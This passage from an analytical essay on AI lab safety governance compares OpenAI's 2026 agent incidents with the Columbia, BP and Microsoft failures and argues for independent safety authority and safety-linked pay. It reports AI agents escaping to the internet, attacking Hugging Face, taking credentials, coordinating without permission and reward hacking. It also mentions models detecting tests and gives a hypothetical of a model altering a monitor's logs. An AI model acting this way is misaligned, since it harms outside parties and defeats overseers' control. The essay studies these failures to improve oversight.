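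Robinson writes that former colleagues are "smart, work hard, and try to make good choices", but that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" (essay quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

The first half of the argument is weaker than it seems, since every industry that learns from accidents still has periodic failures. The claim about scale matters more. Expected harm is roughly the number of runs, times the chance that a run goes badly wrong, times the damage when it does. Even if OpenAI's hundredfold improvement held everywhere, ten times as many runs and ten times the damage per failure would cancel it. One summer of incidents is too little evidence to tell how fast the damage is growing. But averages are the wrong measure if a single failure could be catastrophic, and Robinson is right that a lab cannot learn about catastrophic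 failures by having one.

Robinson adds that models are getting better at detecting tests and may behave differently once in use. If they do, that would weaken the narrow view's strongest point, because passing a test would no longer be good evidence that a model is safe.

OpenAI replied through a spokesperson that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage. Most of these steps improve existing methods. The commitment on capability is different, because keeping it would limit how large a failure could get. That commitment fits awkwardly with Chen's statement a few days earlier that OpenAI would not take itself far off the frontier.

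Robinson and OpenAI are closer on safeguards than the resignation suggests. Robinson wants redundant layers, and OpenAI's November paper is about "defense in depth", which means much the same thing. The two sides disagree about whether a company moving as fast as OpenAI can maintain those layers.

### The decisions behind the failures

Chen claimed that the trouble came from a single cluster, but on the day of the interview OpenAI published a report on another escape, in which agents reached the public internet for the first time since the company had taken preventive measures. The escape shows that dropping the old procedures was not enough, though OpenAI disclosed it, and one further escape does not show that the new procedures have failed.

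A New York Times report is more damaging to this case. According to *OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks*, OpenAI employees warned executives, including the president, Greg Brockman, months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not monitoring models properly during training. If so, the company did not need an accident to discover the gap. OpenAI has now added the monitoring, but that does not explain why the warning was not enough. A spokesperson acknowledged that the company needs to move faster, and said that it has slowed development and held back models that fall short of its safety standards.

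OpenAI's post-mortem can also be criticized for containing little about the company's own decisions. The August summary has four sections on how the agents misbehaved, with quotations from their reasoning, and two paragraphs on how staff handled the warnings. At the time, OpenAI was still reviewing the practices that had shaped its response. METR could not fill the gap because its work did not cover OpenAI's investigation process or planned remedies.

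As a result, readers can learn why one agent hesitated and then went ahead when another wrote "GO", but not why the on-call staff advised against stopping the test on 27 June. Chen's case depends on the staff's reasons, because better monitoring would do little if they understood the alert but expected to get in trouble for halting the test.

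## The case for giving safety staff independent authority

If the on-call staff of 27 June expected trouble for halting a test, telling them to be braver would not have helped much. They would have needed someone senior who could face the consequences for them, and whose standing did not depend on the test finishing. Some accident researchers would give that person a permanent post, with a budget and the authority to stop work.

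Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who has studied disasters in the oil, gas and mining industries, sets out the reasoning in *Organising for Safety* (2019), subtitled *How Structure Creates Culture*. Hopkins thinks that leaders who try to change attitudes directly are starting at the wrong end. Suppose a safety engineer reports to the manager of a plant, and the manager answers for the plant's output. Bad news from the engineer makes the manager's job harder, so the engineer learns to soften it, and head office hears little. Now suppose the engineer reports to a safety executive who has the same rank as the plant manager's boss. That executive looks bad if the engineer misses a danger, so the engineer has a reason to press the point. Plant managers learn that someone will challenge them and start preparing their evidence earlier. After a few years they may think of this as simply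 how the company works. (Hopkins counts bonuses as part of the structure too.)

One of Hopkins's main examples is the oil company BP, which gave the managers of its business units wide freedom and held them to financial targets. An explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, and the Deepwater Horizon blowout killed 11 in 2010. BP then created a central safety and operational risk division, with staff inside the operating businesses who had the power to intervene. BP had no accident on that scale in the following decade, but such accidents are rare at any company, so this is only weak evidence for the new structure.

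### Columbia's missing photographs

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia shows in more detail what happens when staff have no such route for raising a concern. On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after launch, a suitcase-sized piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle's fuel tank and hit its left wing. Analysts saw the strike on film the next day but could not see what damage it had done. Bob Page, who chaired their group, asked the shuttle manager Wayne Hale about getting the military to photograph the wing in orbit.

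NASA formed a Debris Assessment Team to work out how bad the damage might be. On 21 January its engineers agreed they needed pictures. Rodney Rocha, the team's co-chair, emailed a manager in his own engineering department to ask whether NASA could "petition (beg)" outside agencies for help. A contractor's manager passed on a similar request. The next morning Hale began making arrangements with the Department of Defense.

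Linda Ham chaired the Mission Management Team, which ran the flight. When she heard about the requests, she asked several colleagues, but not the Debris Assessment Team, whether anyone had a formal requirement for the pictures. None of those she asked knew of one, and she cancelled the approach to the military. Rocha drafted an email calling the decision "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but never sent it.

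The engineers now had to prove that they needed the pictures, without having the pictures as evidence. They fell back on a computer model called Crater, which NASA had calibrated on debris about 400 times smaller than the foam. Crater predicted that the foam could have gone through the heat-resistant tiles, but the engineers discounted this because the model usually overestimated damage. On 24 January they presented their work, with its uncertainties, to a manager, who gave Ham's team a short summary. The team concluded that the foam posed no danger to the flight. Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

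The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, counted three separate requests for images. It observed that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, although NASA's usual rule required proof that it was safe. Ham was also due to help manage the next launch, about a month away, and a finding that foam was dangerous would have delayed it. NASA had safety staff at the meetings, but the board found them "present but passive".

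Ham's beliefs, more than the reporting structure, may explain why she cancelled the request. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights without disaster, and she seems to have sincerely believed that this strike would only require repairs after landing. She had also told colleagues that little could be done in orbit about any damage. An independent official with the same beliefs would have cancelled the request too. A separate reporting line therefore helps most when the official at the top of it must hear from the worried engineers, which Ham did not do.

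### What NASA built and then altered

The investigation board wanted to take some decisions away from the shuttle programme. It recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and be the only body able to waive them. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own funding and direct authority over the shuttle programme's safety staff.

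The power over waivers directly addresses a problem in the Challenger case, where Lawrence Mulloy could waive the launch constraint on the boosters himself. Under the board's design, he would have had to ask someone else to waive it.

NASA put its chief engineer in charge of the new authority. The chief engineer issued warrants to individual experts, each of whom could approve or refuse changes to the requirements for a particular system or discipline. NASA also opened an engineering and safety centre that could run its own tests on problems anywhere in the agency. It gave headquarters a bigger part in choosing and appraising each space centre's safety director.

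In 2006 Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator since 2005, replaced the short-lived warrants with a system that ran through the space centres' engineering departments. Engineers assigned to a programme still had a chain of command outside it, and disputes could still reach the administrator. The argument for the change was that the centres held most of the expertise and that a few warrant holders could not keep up with everything. The drawback was that authority moved closer to the people doing the work and their local loyalties.

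That June, Discovery was nearly ready to fly, but foam on part of its fuel tank might still break off. Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety, and Christopher Scolese, the chief engineer, both formally recorded a "no-go". Griffin overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged, and that a delay would leave less time for the remaining flights before the fleet retired. O'Connor and Scolese accepted that the crew had a refuge and did not appeal. Discovery launched on 4 July and came home safely.

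The safe return does not prove Griffin right, since NASA had made the same inference after every flight with eroded O-rings. But 2006 was very different from 2003, when the objection was an email that was never sent. This time two high-ranking people signed their objections, and the administrator had to explain in public why he was flying anyway. Some of this change must be due to the accident itself, because after it few people at NASA needed reminding that foam was dangerous.

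The results of NASA's surveys were less dramatic. Behavioral Science Technology, a consultancy that NASA hired, surveyed staff in early 2004 and found that they were strongly committed to safety in principle but not fully comfortable raising safety concerns with management. A second survey that September, in the parts of NASA where the consultants had started work, found improvement. But this was six months into a well-publicised programme, so the scores may partly reflect what staff thought their managers wanted to hear. In August 2005, seven members of the group that NASA had appointed to check its return to flight added their own statement, arguing that weaknesses in leadership and accountability remained after the reforms.

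### Who decides at the labs

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and planned safeguards for a major release. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate. The chief executive or a designee then decides, and may accept whatever risk remains. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, leadership appoints the group's chair and members to one-year terms. Leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The group is supposed to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which puts the burden on it to justify any objection.

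OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a board committee of the nonprofit foundation that oversees the company, and it can require safeguards or halt a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, reviewed how this arrangement had worked since October 2025. It quotes court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. The committee's questions had also held up other releases, and Kolter reported no pushback. NASA's safety staff had no comparable record at the time of the Columbia accident in 2003.

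But the committee consists of part-time board members, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it had any dedicated staff. As of September, Kolter was the only member of the foundation's board who did not also sit on the company's board. The OpenAI Foundation has since added Paul Christiano, who came from the US government's centre for AI standards, to its board and the committee. He will attend the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. The committee can still act only on information that reaches it, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the message board in May, the alert on 27 June or the restart on 7 July.

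The advisory group may not have had a say either, because its listed duties centre on deployments and ExploitGym was a research test. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and Europe, and it applies mainly to models that customers can use. So OpenAI's process for dangerous models seems not to have covered the most dangerous work of the summer.

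OpenAI also has a version of NASA's waiver problem. Its Preparedness Framework requires it to halt development of a model with "Critical" abilities until it has specified matching safeguards. By September, OpenAI had classed Astra as Critical in hacking and restarted its largest training run, but Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI had not updated the framework to specify those safeguards. OpenAI had paused, tightened its security and promised to revise the framework, but the leaders responsible for training also decided when the rule allowed training to continue.

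Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer jointly decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that can elect a majority of its directors. Requiring a joint decision comes close to giving the officer a veto. But Jared Kaplan, who took the post in 2024, was also Anthropic's chief science officer, so he had a large part in leading the research he checked.

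The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework provides for bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council to approve the response when a model nears a dangerous level of ability. The framework does not specify what happens if a council and a product team disagree. All three labs therefore have people whose job is to object, but they mostly lack, at least in public documents, an objector whom the builders did not choose.

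### OpenAI's July reorganisation

Days before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, had told colleagues that he was leaving. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) cites a Wired report on a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, already a vice president of research, took a new post covering both research and safety, and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under her. According to Stan's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026), this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

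Several other people with safety roles left around the same time. Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* notes that Joshua Achiam resigned a few days before the news about Heidecke. Achiam led the Mission Alignment team until OpenAI dissolved it in February. Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired the Safety Advisory Group in 2025, also left in July, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, followed in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Nothing public ties these departures to the incident.

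The Financial Times and OpenAI disagree about whether the company disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. The newspaper reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) first repeated the story and then added OpenAI's response: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain. The newspaper did not withdraw its report.

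| Step | Date | What OpenAI knew by then |
|---|---|---|
| Heidecke tells staff of his departure | Week of 6 July | Staff had traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym and found that agents had taken over an internal service; tests restarted on 7 July |
| Wired reports the joint research and safety post | 10 July | The same; agents collected Hugging Face credentials that day, unnoticed |
| Reported break-up of the Preparedness team | End of July | OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, as it had announced on 21 July |
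| OpenAI denies the break-up | 18 August | Its security team had also recorded the Australian breach, but had not told Australia |

OpenAI put safety under research before the attack began, so critics cannot fault it for responding to the attack that way. The change also could not have caused the failures of May and June. Some OpenAI staff knew about the earlier warnings when Chen wrote the memo, but there is no public evidence that Chen knew about them.

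Timing is a weaker excuse for the changes at the end of July. Both sides agree that OpenAI gave responsibility for separate dangers to senior staff in existing teams. Constantin argues that no single team then had an overview of all the dangers. OpenAI in effect answers that Jain had one. That may be enough for dangers that fit one subject, but the Hugging Face attack involved hacking skill, cheating for reward and agents that coordinated without permission. A specialist in any one of these could have thought the attack was someone else's responsibility.

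### Whether to separate or embed safety staff

Chen's reason for the merger was that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. Chen told Wired that safety needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches, according to PYMNTS. A separate team often sees a model only when it is nearly finished. By then the researchers have chosen the training data and the rewards, customers are expecting a release date, and any objection is hard to act on. An evaluator who works alongside the researchers can object while a change would still take only an afternoon.

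Separation can also leave safety staff uninformed, because researchers may stop inviting them to meetings, explain less, and treat them as an obstacle to get past at the end. NASA created a safety office at headquarters after Challenger, but 17 years later its safety staff attended the Columbia meetings and had no effect on them. The 2003 investigation board seems to have recognized this problem, because it called for an authority made up of engineers who would do their own hazard analysis, not just a larger safety department.

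The usual reply is that safety staff can work inside a research team and report to two managers. The research lead directs their daily work, while a safety executive hires and appraises them and decides their promotions. BP's central division worked roughly like this after 2010, as did NASA's programme engineers after 2006. Working inside the team would get safety staff information sooner, and reporting to the safety executive as well would prevent divided loyalty.

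Independent authority for safety staff works only if they and the research staff report to managers who are really separate. When those managers disagree, the dispute goes to the lowest-ranking person who manages both. If that is the chief executive, a disagreement about safety becomes visible at the top of the company. At OpenAI, research and safety staff have both reported to Glaese since July, so at least some disagreements could end with an executive responsible for both groups. Glaese's background in alignment may make this arrangement better than it looks on an organization chart, but that advantage depends on who holds the post, and labs change their executives often.

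Independence also creates two problems that Hopkins's admirers tend to overlook. People who can stop work but never have to deliver anything have little reason to avoid false alarms. Researchers who expect someone else to catch their mistakes may check their own work less carefully. Neither problem seems serious enough to reject independence, but both are reasons to limit how long a stop can last without review.

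### An anomaly ten days before release

Suppose an evaluator is testing a model that a lab plans to release in ten days. In 3 of 400 runs, the model appears to have altered the log that a safety monitor reads. The release team suspects a bug in the test software. The lab's safety framework allows this behaviour in no more than 1 run in 10,000.

The true rate could be zero if the bug explains all three cases, or about 75 times the limit if it explains none. Three odd logs do not rule out a bug, so it would be hard to prove that the model is dangerous. Proving that it is safe would also be hard, because the release team would have to fix the software and then see about 30,000 runs without a single case to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. The lab's decision in the ten days available therefore depends heavily on who has the burden of proof.

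In an advisory structure, the evaluator writes up the finding, and a safety group meets three days later and recommends delaying the release by a week. The group tells the chief executive that the logs are worrying. The release team says that the logs probably reflect a bug and that a competitor is about to launch. The chief executive may well choose the delay, but preparations for the release continue in the meantime, and the group can do nothing more if the chief executive decides against it. A board committee could reverse that decision if someone told the committee about it in the remaining week.

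In an embedded structure, the evaluator can go directly to the person who wrote the test software. If they find the bug within hours, this is easily the best of the three arrangements. If they don't, the evaluator has to ask the research lead for more time, and the research lead is the person who promised the date. An evaluator who also has a manager in safety can take the request to that manager, and the two managers' common superior settles it. An evaluator without a second manager has to decide how hard to press their own boss.

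In an independent structure, the head of safety suspends the release on the first day. The release team then has to fix the software and produce the clean runs, so it has a strong incentive to work quickly. If it thinks the suspension is unreasonable, it can appeal to the chief executive and then to the board committee, but the release stays suspended until one of them rules. The danger is that many suspensions could be needless. If only one anomaly in twenty turned out to be real, the lab would have nineteen needless suspensions for each useful one, and researchers might stop reporting odd logs.

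| Structure | Who may stop the release | Who must prove what | Who hears an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Chief executive, or the board | The evaluator and the safety group must show that a delay is justified | A board committee, if someone tells it |
| Embedded | Research lead | The evaluator must persuade the research lead | The managers' common superior, if there is a second manager |
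| Independent | Head of safety | The release team must show that the model is within the limit | Chief executive, then the board committee |

A lab could combine the last two by embedding its evaluators and having them report to an independent head of safety. The evaluators could then look for the bug with the researchers on the first morning, and the suspension would matter only if they failed to find it.

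In this design, the chief executive can still overrule the head of safety, as Griffin overruled O'Connor and Scolese. Removing that power would give the chief executive a strong incentive to appoint a compliant head of safety, so an override that is hard to use quietly may protect independence better than a ban.

### A specification

A lab would have to settle six matters in writing to give its safety staff independent authority. The specific numbers are debatable.

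- Appointment and removal: The board's safety committee appoints the head of safety for a fixed term of about four years, long enough to outlast several models. Only the committee can remove the head of safety, and it publishes its reason. One-year terms in the gift of the chief executive, like those of OpenAI's advisory group, do the opposite.
- Budget: The committee sets the safety team's staff and computing power each year. Nobody who answers for a release date can cut either in the middle of the year.
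- Access: Safety staff can read the logs and alerts of every training run and test without asking permission, including those for models that the lab never plans to release. The committee has a few full-time staff of its own, so that it does not depend on the chief executive for news.
- Stop authority: The head of safety can halt a run, test or release at once, and so can the safety officer on call. A halt lapses after five working days unless the head of safety renews it. Before then, work resumes only with the head of safety's signature or after a successful appeal, which would have covered the restart of 7 July.
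- Appeal: Those who want to go ahead can appeal to the chief executive, who must rule within two days, while the work stays stopped. If the chief executive sides with them, the head of safety can take the case to the committee before work resumes.
- Written reasons: Anyone who overrules a halt or waives a safeguard signs a dated statement of the risk they are accepting and the evidence they relied on. The committee receives every statement, outside auditors can read them, and the lab publishes the number each year.

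## The case for changing what people are rewarded for

A head of safety with the right to halt any release would still have to use it against colleagues who gain when the release goes ahead. Engineers are promoted for models that reach customers, managers have promised a date, and most of the staff own shares. People who want to change rewards first expect that the head of safety would otherwise soon stop using the right, or that researchers would learn to keep awkward findings from anyone who could act on them. They would start with pay, promotion, deadlines and the allocation of computing power.

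This can happen without greed, because even an engineer who cares a great deal about safety has limited time and will tend to spend it on whatever their manager asks about.

### The multitask problem

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, asked why so many employers pay fixed wages when they could pay for results. Their answer starts from the fact that most jobs involve several tasks, some much easier to measure than others. If an employer strongly rewards the tasks that are easy to measure, workers shift effort to them from the others.

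A small version of their model shows the mechanism. Suppose an engineer divides effort between speed, *s*, and checking, *c*, and that the strain of the work is ½*s*² + ½*c*² + ½*sc*. The last term means that effort on one task makes the other more tiring. The engineer adds effort to each task until the extra strain equals the reward:

- for speed, *s* + ½*c* = the reward for speed
- for checking, *c* + ½*s* = the reward for checking

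At first the engineer's only reward for either speed or checking is professional pride, worth 1 for each task, and the engineer puts ⅔ units of effort into each. The lab then adds a bonus of ½ for speed, which is easy to measure because releases have dates. Effort on speed rises to 1⅓ and effort on checking falls to ⅓. The bonus has halved the checking, even though the engineer takes as much pride in careful work as before.

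In this example, the lab gains two units of speed for every unit of checking it loses. If a unit of checking is worth more than twice a unit of speed, the lab would do better to pay no bonus, even though it can measure speed perfectly.

The result depends on the two tasks competing for effort. When good checks also speed up the work, as automated tests often do, rewarding speed can increase checking. So the theory applies best to slow, tedious checks that seldom find anything, which describes a lot of safety work.

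An employer can respond by weakening the reward for speed, finding a way to measure checking, or giving the two tasks to different people. Measuring checking is the most popular response and the easiest to get wrong, as BP found. The case for dividing the tasks is also an economic argument for a separate safety team.

### BP and the wrong measure

BP took over the Texas City refinery when it merged with Amoco. In 1999 BP's chief executive set a target of cutting business units' cash costs by at least 25%. The head of refining told managers to treat this as a directive, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007). One refinery's leader thought the cut was unsafe and refused to make it in full. Texas City came close to the target, partly by cutting inspection and maintenance staff, training courses, fire drills and safety committee meetings.

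Merritt (2007), who chaired the safety board, told Congress that the refinery had cut training positions by nearly 75%. It had also gone from two control-room operators to one for the unit that later exploded and the unit beside it. Two years later it gave the remaining operator a third unit to watch.

In 2002 Texas City's new director ordered a study, which warned of "serious concerns about the potential for a major site incident" after more than 80 leaks in two years. It recommended spending another $235 million on maintenance. That October, BP's vice president for refining told managers that the business was in financial "crisis mode" and should curb spending. Around the same time, the site's managers decided to keep an old type of vent that discharged into the open air. In 2004 they added a goal of cutting maintenance spending by 25%.

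A furnace pipe burst at a BP site in March 2004 and caused a $30 million fire. Workers had found the pipe wearing thin during a shutdown, and managers had restarted the unit without repairing it. BP's investigators blamed "intimidation to meet schedule and budget". They added that the site's incentives "may encourage hiding mistakes" and wrote, "Bad news is not encouraged."

On 23 March 2005, operators restarting another unit overfilled a tower. Flammable liquid poured out of one of the old vents, and its vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring more than 170.

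The refinery's main measure of safety was its injury rate, which in 2004 was the lowest in its history. But that rate mostly reflects falls, cuts and vehicle accidents, which are frequent enough to count every year. Explosions come from leaks, corrosion and failed alarms, and a plant can neglect these for years without hurting anyone. The industry calls the control of such hazards process safety. Hopkins and Maslen explain in *Risky Rewards* that BP paid bonuses at every level largely for output and low costs, and that the safety part of the bonus depended mostly on injury statistics. BP could have counted dangerous gas releases instead, since the refinery had numerous releases each year.

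BP had tried to solve the multitask problem by measuring safety, but the measure it chose tracked something else. Its managers then had a number that made the cuts look safe.

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), chaired by former US secretary of state James Baker, reached much the same view. It found that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety and had not always provided the resources safety required. It thought BP's system probably led staff to underreport accidents and near misses. The panel did not have enough information to conclude whether BP had ever deliberately withheld funds from safety, and BP disputed that budget cuts had hurt safety at all, as EHS Today's *CSB* reported.

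Two of the panel's other findings suggest that incentives were not the only cause. Other companies also judged process safety by injury rates, and BP's five American refineries had quite different cultures even though they answered to the same head office. The panel found a very open and trusting culture at Cherry Point, but not at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting. Pay and budgets put pressure on every site, but local managers evidently had some influence over how much of that pressure reached their staff.

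### From the refinery to the well

The Baker panel recommended tying a significant part of refinery managers' pay, and of other workers' variable pay, to process safety. Tony Hayward, who became BP's chief executive in 2007, promised to "focus like a laser on safety", a phrase ProPublica later raised with the company in *The Questions BP Didn't Answer* (2010). BP spent more than $1 billion on Texas City, but in October 2009 the US workplace safety regulator proposed a record fine of $87.4 million because BP had left hazards there uncorrected.

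The Deepwater Horizon blowout followed in April 2010, at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. The well was about six weeks behind schedule and more than $50 million over budget, and the rig cost about $1 million a day. On 8 March, oil and gas pushed into the well and the crew took about half an hour to notice. BP did not formally investigate this near miss. On 20 April the crew misread a pressure test and carried on. Oil and gas pushed into the well again, and 11 people were killed. Senior visitors from BP and Transocean, the rig's owner, were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time injury.

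Hopkins and Maslen found that BP's bonuses in the Gulf of Mexico, like those at Texas City, did nothing to direct attention to major hazards, even though BP had had five years to learn how major hazards differ from injuries. This was partly because the panel had looked only at refineries, and drilling was a separate business with its own managers and targets.

The presidential commission on the spill identified a series of decisions at Macondo that saved time and increased risk. But its chief counsel, Fred Bartlit, said that investigators had not found a single case in which someone consciously chose money over safety. BP's incentives could still have contributed. The finding fits the multitask problem rather well, because the engineer in that model spends less time on checks without ever deciding to be unsafe.

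Bob Dudley, who replaced Hayward, made safety the only basis for staff bonuses in the last quarter of 2010. By 2012, safety accounted for 30% of the annual bonus of BP's top executives, the highest share Hopkins and Maslen had seen. Leaks and spills were one of the safety measures. BP's losses from the blowout were around $40 billion, a third of its market value beforehand. The company therefore already had an enormous financial reason to avoid a blowout, but its managers had much less of one because they answered for annual results and often moved to a new post within a couple of years.

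### Microsoft ties pay to security

In the summer of 2023, Chinese hackers used a stolen digital key to forge logins to Microsoft's email service. They reached 22 organisations, according to Claims Journal (2024), and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to CIO Dive. The State Department noticed first and told Microsoft.

The key dated from 2016 and Microsoft should have retired it. Staff had once replaced such keys by hand, but they stopped in 2021 after the process contributed to a large outage, and Microsoft had not yet automated it. An old key causes no trouble until someone steals it, whereas customers complain about an outage within minutes.

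In April 2024, the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that examined major hacks, concluded that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate and requires an overhaul", according to a summary reproduced in Schneier on Security's *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (2024). Microsoft had announced such a change before. The board recalled a 2002 memo in which Bill Gates told staff to choose security over new features, and judged that the company had since drifted away from it.

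This time, Microsoft tied rewards to security. In May 2024, it said that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on security milestones. Brad Smith, its president, told Congress in June that security would determine a third of the individual-performance part of each leader's bonus. In August, Microsoft made security a "core priority" in every employee's performance review, which managers would consider when deciding on promotions and rewards.

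For the year to June 2024, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked the board to reduce his cash bonus in light of the company's security failures, and received about $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. But his total pay rose from $48.5 million to $79.1 million, because the value of his stock awards rose by far more than his bonus fell.

In September 2024, Microsoft said it had the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time on security and had removed 730,000 unused applications. In April 2025, it judged that 5 of its 28 security objectives were nearly complete and that 11 more had advanced significantly. Microsoft set these targets and assessed its own progress, and its leaders' bonuses now depend partly on progress of this kind.

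Microsoft's security record since then has been mixed. In July 2025 hackers, some of them working for the Chinese state, broke into hundreds of organisations through SharePoint, a document-sharing product. Microsoft had issued a patch that month, but it did not fully fix the flaws. Also in July, Dirk-jan Mollema, a Dutch researcher, reported a flaw that could have given an attacker control of almost any customer's account directory. Microsoft fixed it within days and found no sign that anyone had used it.

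A company that rewards security would hope for a repair this fast. The SharePoint break-in affected older software that customers ran on their own machines, while most of Microsoft's reforms concerned its cloud services. This could be the multitask problem again, with employees focusing on the systems on the scorecard. It could also be bad luck, or a result of how long it takes to clean up decades of old code. Microsoft changed pay, staffing and management at the same time, so nobody can say how much the change in pay contributed.

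### What the labs reward

Staff at the leading labs get much of their pay in shares, so their wealth depends on the company's value. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that stock pay at OpenAI averaged about $1.5 million per employee. Сарычева reports in *OpenAI выкупила акции сотрудников на $7 млрд* that OpenAI has since spent $7 billion buying shares back from its staff, at a price that valued the company at $852 billion.

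Anthropic priced its first public share offering on 18 November at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026), which valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also said in November that it expected to be ready to list in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

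A lab has the most reason to avoid bad news in the months before it goes public, and afterwards it has quarterly targets to meet. Sharma (2026) suggests in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that investors should test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and argues that the company plays down to investors its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

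Anthropic has some protection against this pressure. It tells investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must balance their financial interests against a public benefit. Its co-founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders, so they can disappoint other shareholders without losing control. They have also pledged 80% of their Anthropic shares to charity, which reduces what they would gain from a higher share price. These protections don't relieve middle managers of their own financial pressures and release deadlines.

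No safety condition on executives' pay at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind is publicly known. *Anthropic's Amodei made $18 million last year*, a Reuters article carried by KSL, describes new stock awards for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei, based on Reuters' review of the company's filing. The awards depend partly on their staying at the company and partly on the share offering. The article mentions no safety condition, though it may not cover every condition. OpenAI does not yet have to publish its executives' pay.

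Computing power is also a reward, because researchers who cannot run experiments have no results to show when they are considered for promotion. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up the team that month. Fortune reported, from unnamed sources, that managers had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that it had never received close to the promised fifth.

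OpenAI promised a fifth of its mid-2023 computing power, so the promised share of its total computing would have shrunk even if OpenAI had kept the promise. If a lab's computing triples every year, a fifth of the 2023 total is less than 1% of the total three years later. To make a useful promise, a lab would specify a share of its current computing, say what counts as safety work, and publish how much the safety team used. OpenAI's planned shift of computing in 2026 at least starts from current training.

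### A safety bonus against an on-time release

All the figures in this example are invented except the 30%, which is the proportion of bonuses that BP tied to safety from 2012. A manager at a lab has an annual bonus of $300,000, of which 30%, or $90,000, depends on safety. The manager also owns $10 million in shares. Finishing a safety check would delay a release by a month. Releasing on time would raise the share price by 3%, which is worth $300,000 to the manager. A serious accident would lower the price by 20% and cost the manager $2 million.

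With no safety bonus, a manager who thinks only about money can expect to gain by releasing on time if the chance of an accident is below 15% ($300,000 divided by $2 million).

| What the manager loses | Releasing on time pays if the chance of an accident is below |
|---|---|
| No safety-linked pay | 15% |
| $90,000 bonus, only if there is an accident | 14.4% |
| $90,000 bonus, for releasing with the check unfinished | 10.5% |
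| The same, plus $200,000 in shares | About 0.5% |

A bonus for avoiding accidents barely changes a manager's decision about whether to finish safety checks, because the manager will probably collect it either way. A bonus for finishing the checks does more, but still leaves the manager better off running a one-in-ten risk of a serious accident. Safety-linked pay is enough to change that only when it includes some of the manager's shares. A lab could do this by holding back part of each stock award for several years and cancelling it if the manager had bypassed a safeguard.

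The result depends on how much a delay lowers the share price. If a short delay lowered it by only 0.5%, the manager would lose $50,000, and the $90,000 bonus would more than cover the loss. So ordinary safety bonuses may work for minor delays but not for delays to the most important launches. The calculation also leaves out harm to people who own no shares, which may be most of the harm.

People care about more than money, and the writer Daniel Pink argues that satisfaction in the work motivates them more than bonuses do. Hopkins and Maslen reply that a bonus also conveys a manager's opinion, since a large one feels like congratulations and a small one like criticism. If they are right, a $90,000 bonus could influence behaviour more than the money alone would, but applause after a launch also conveys approval and could influence behaviour too.

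### Paying people without paying them to hide problems

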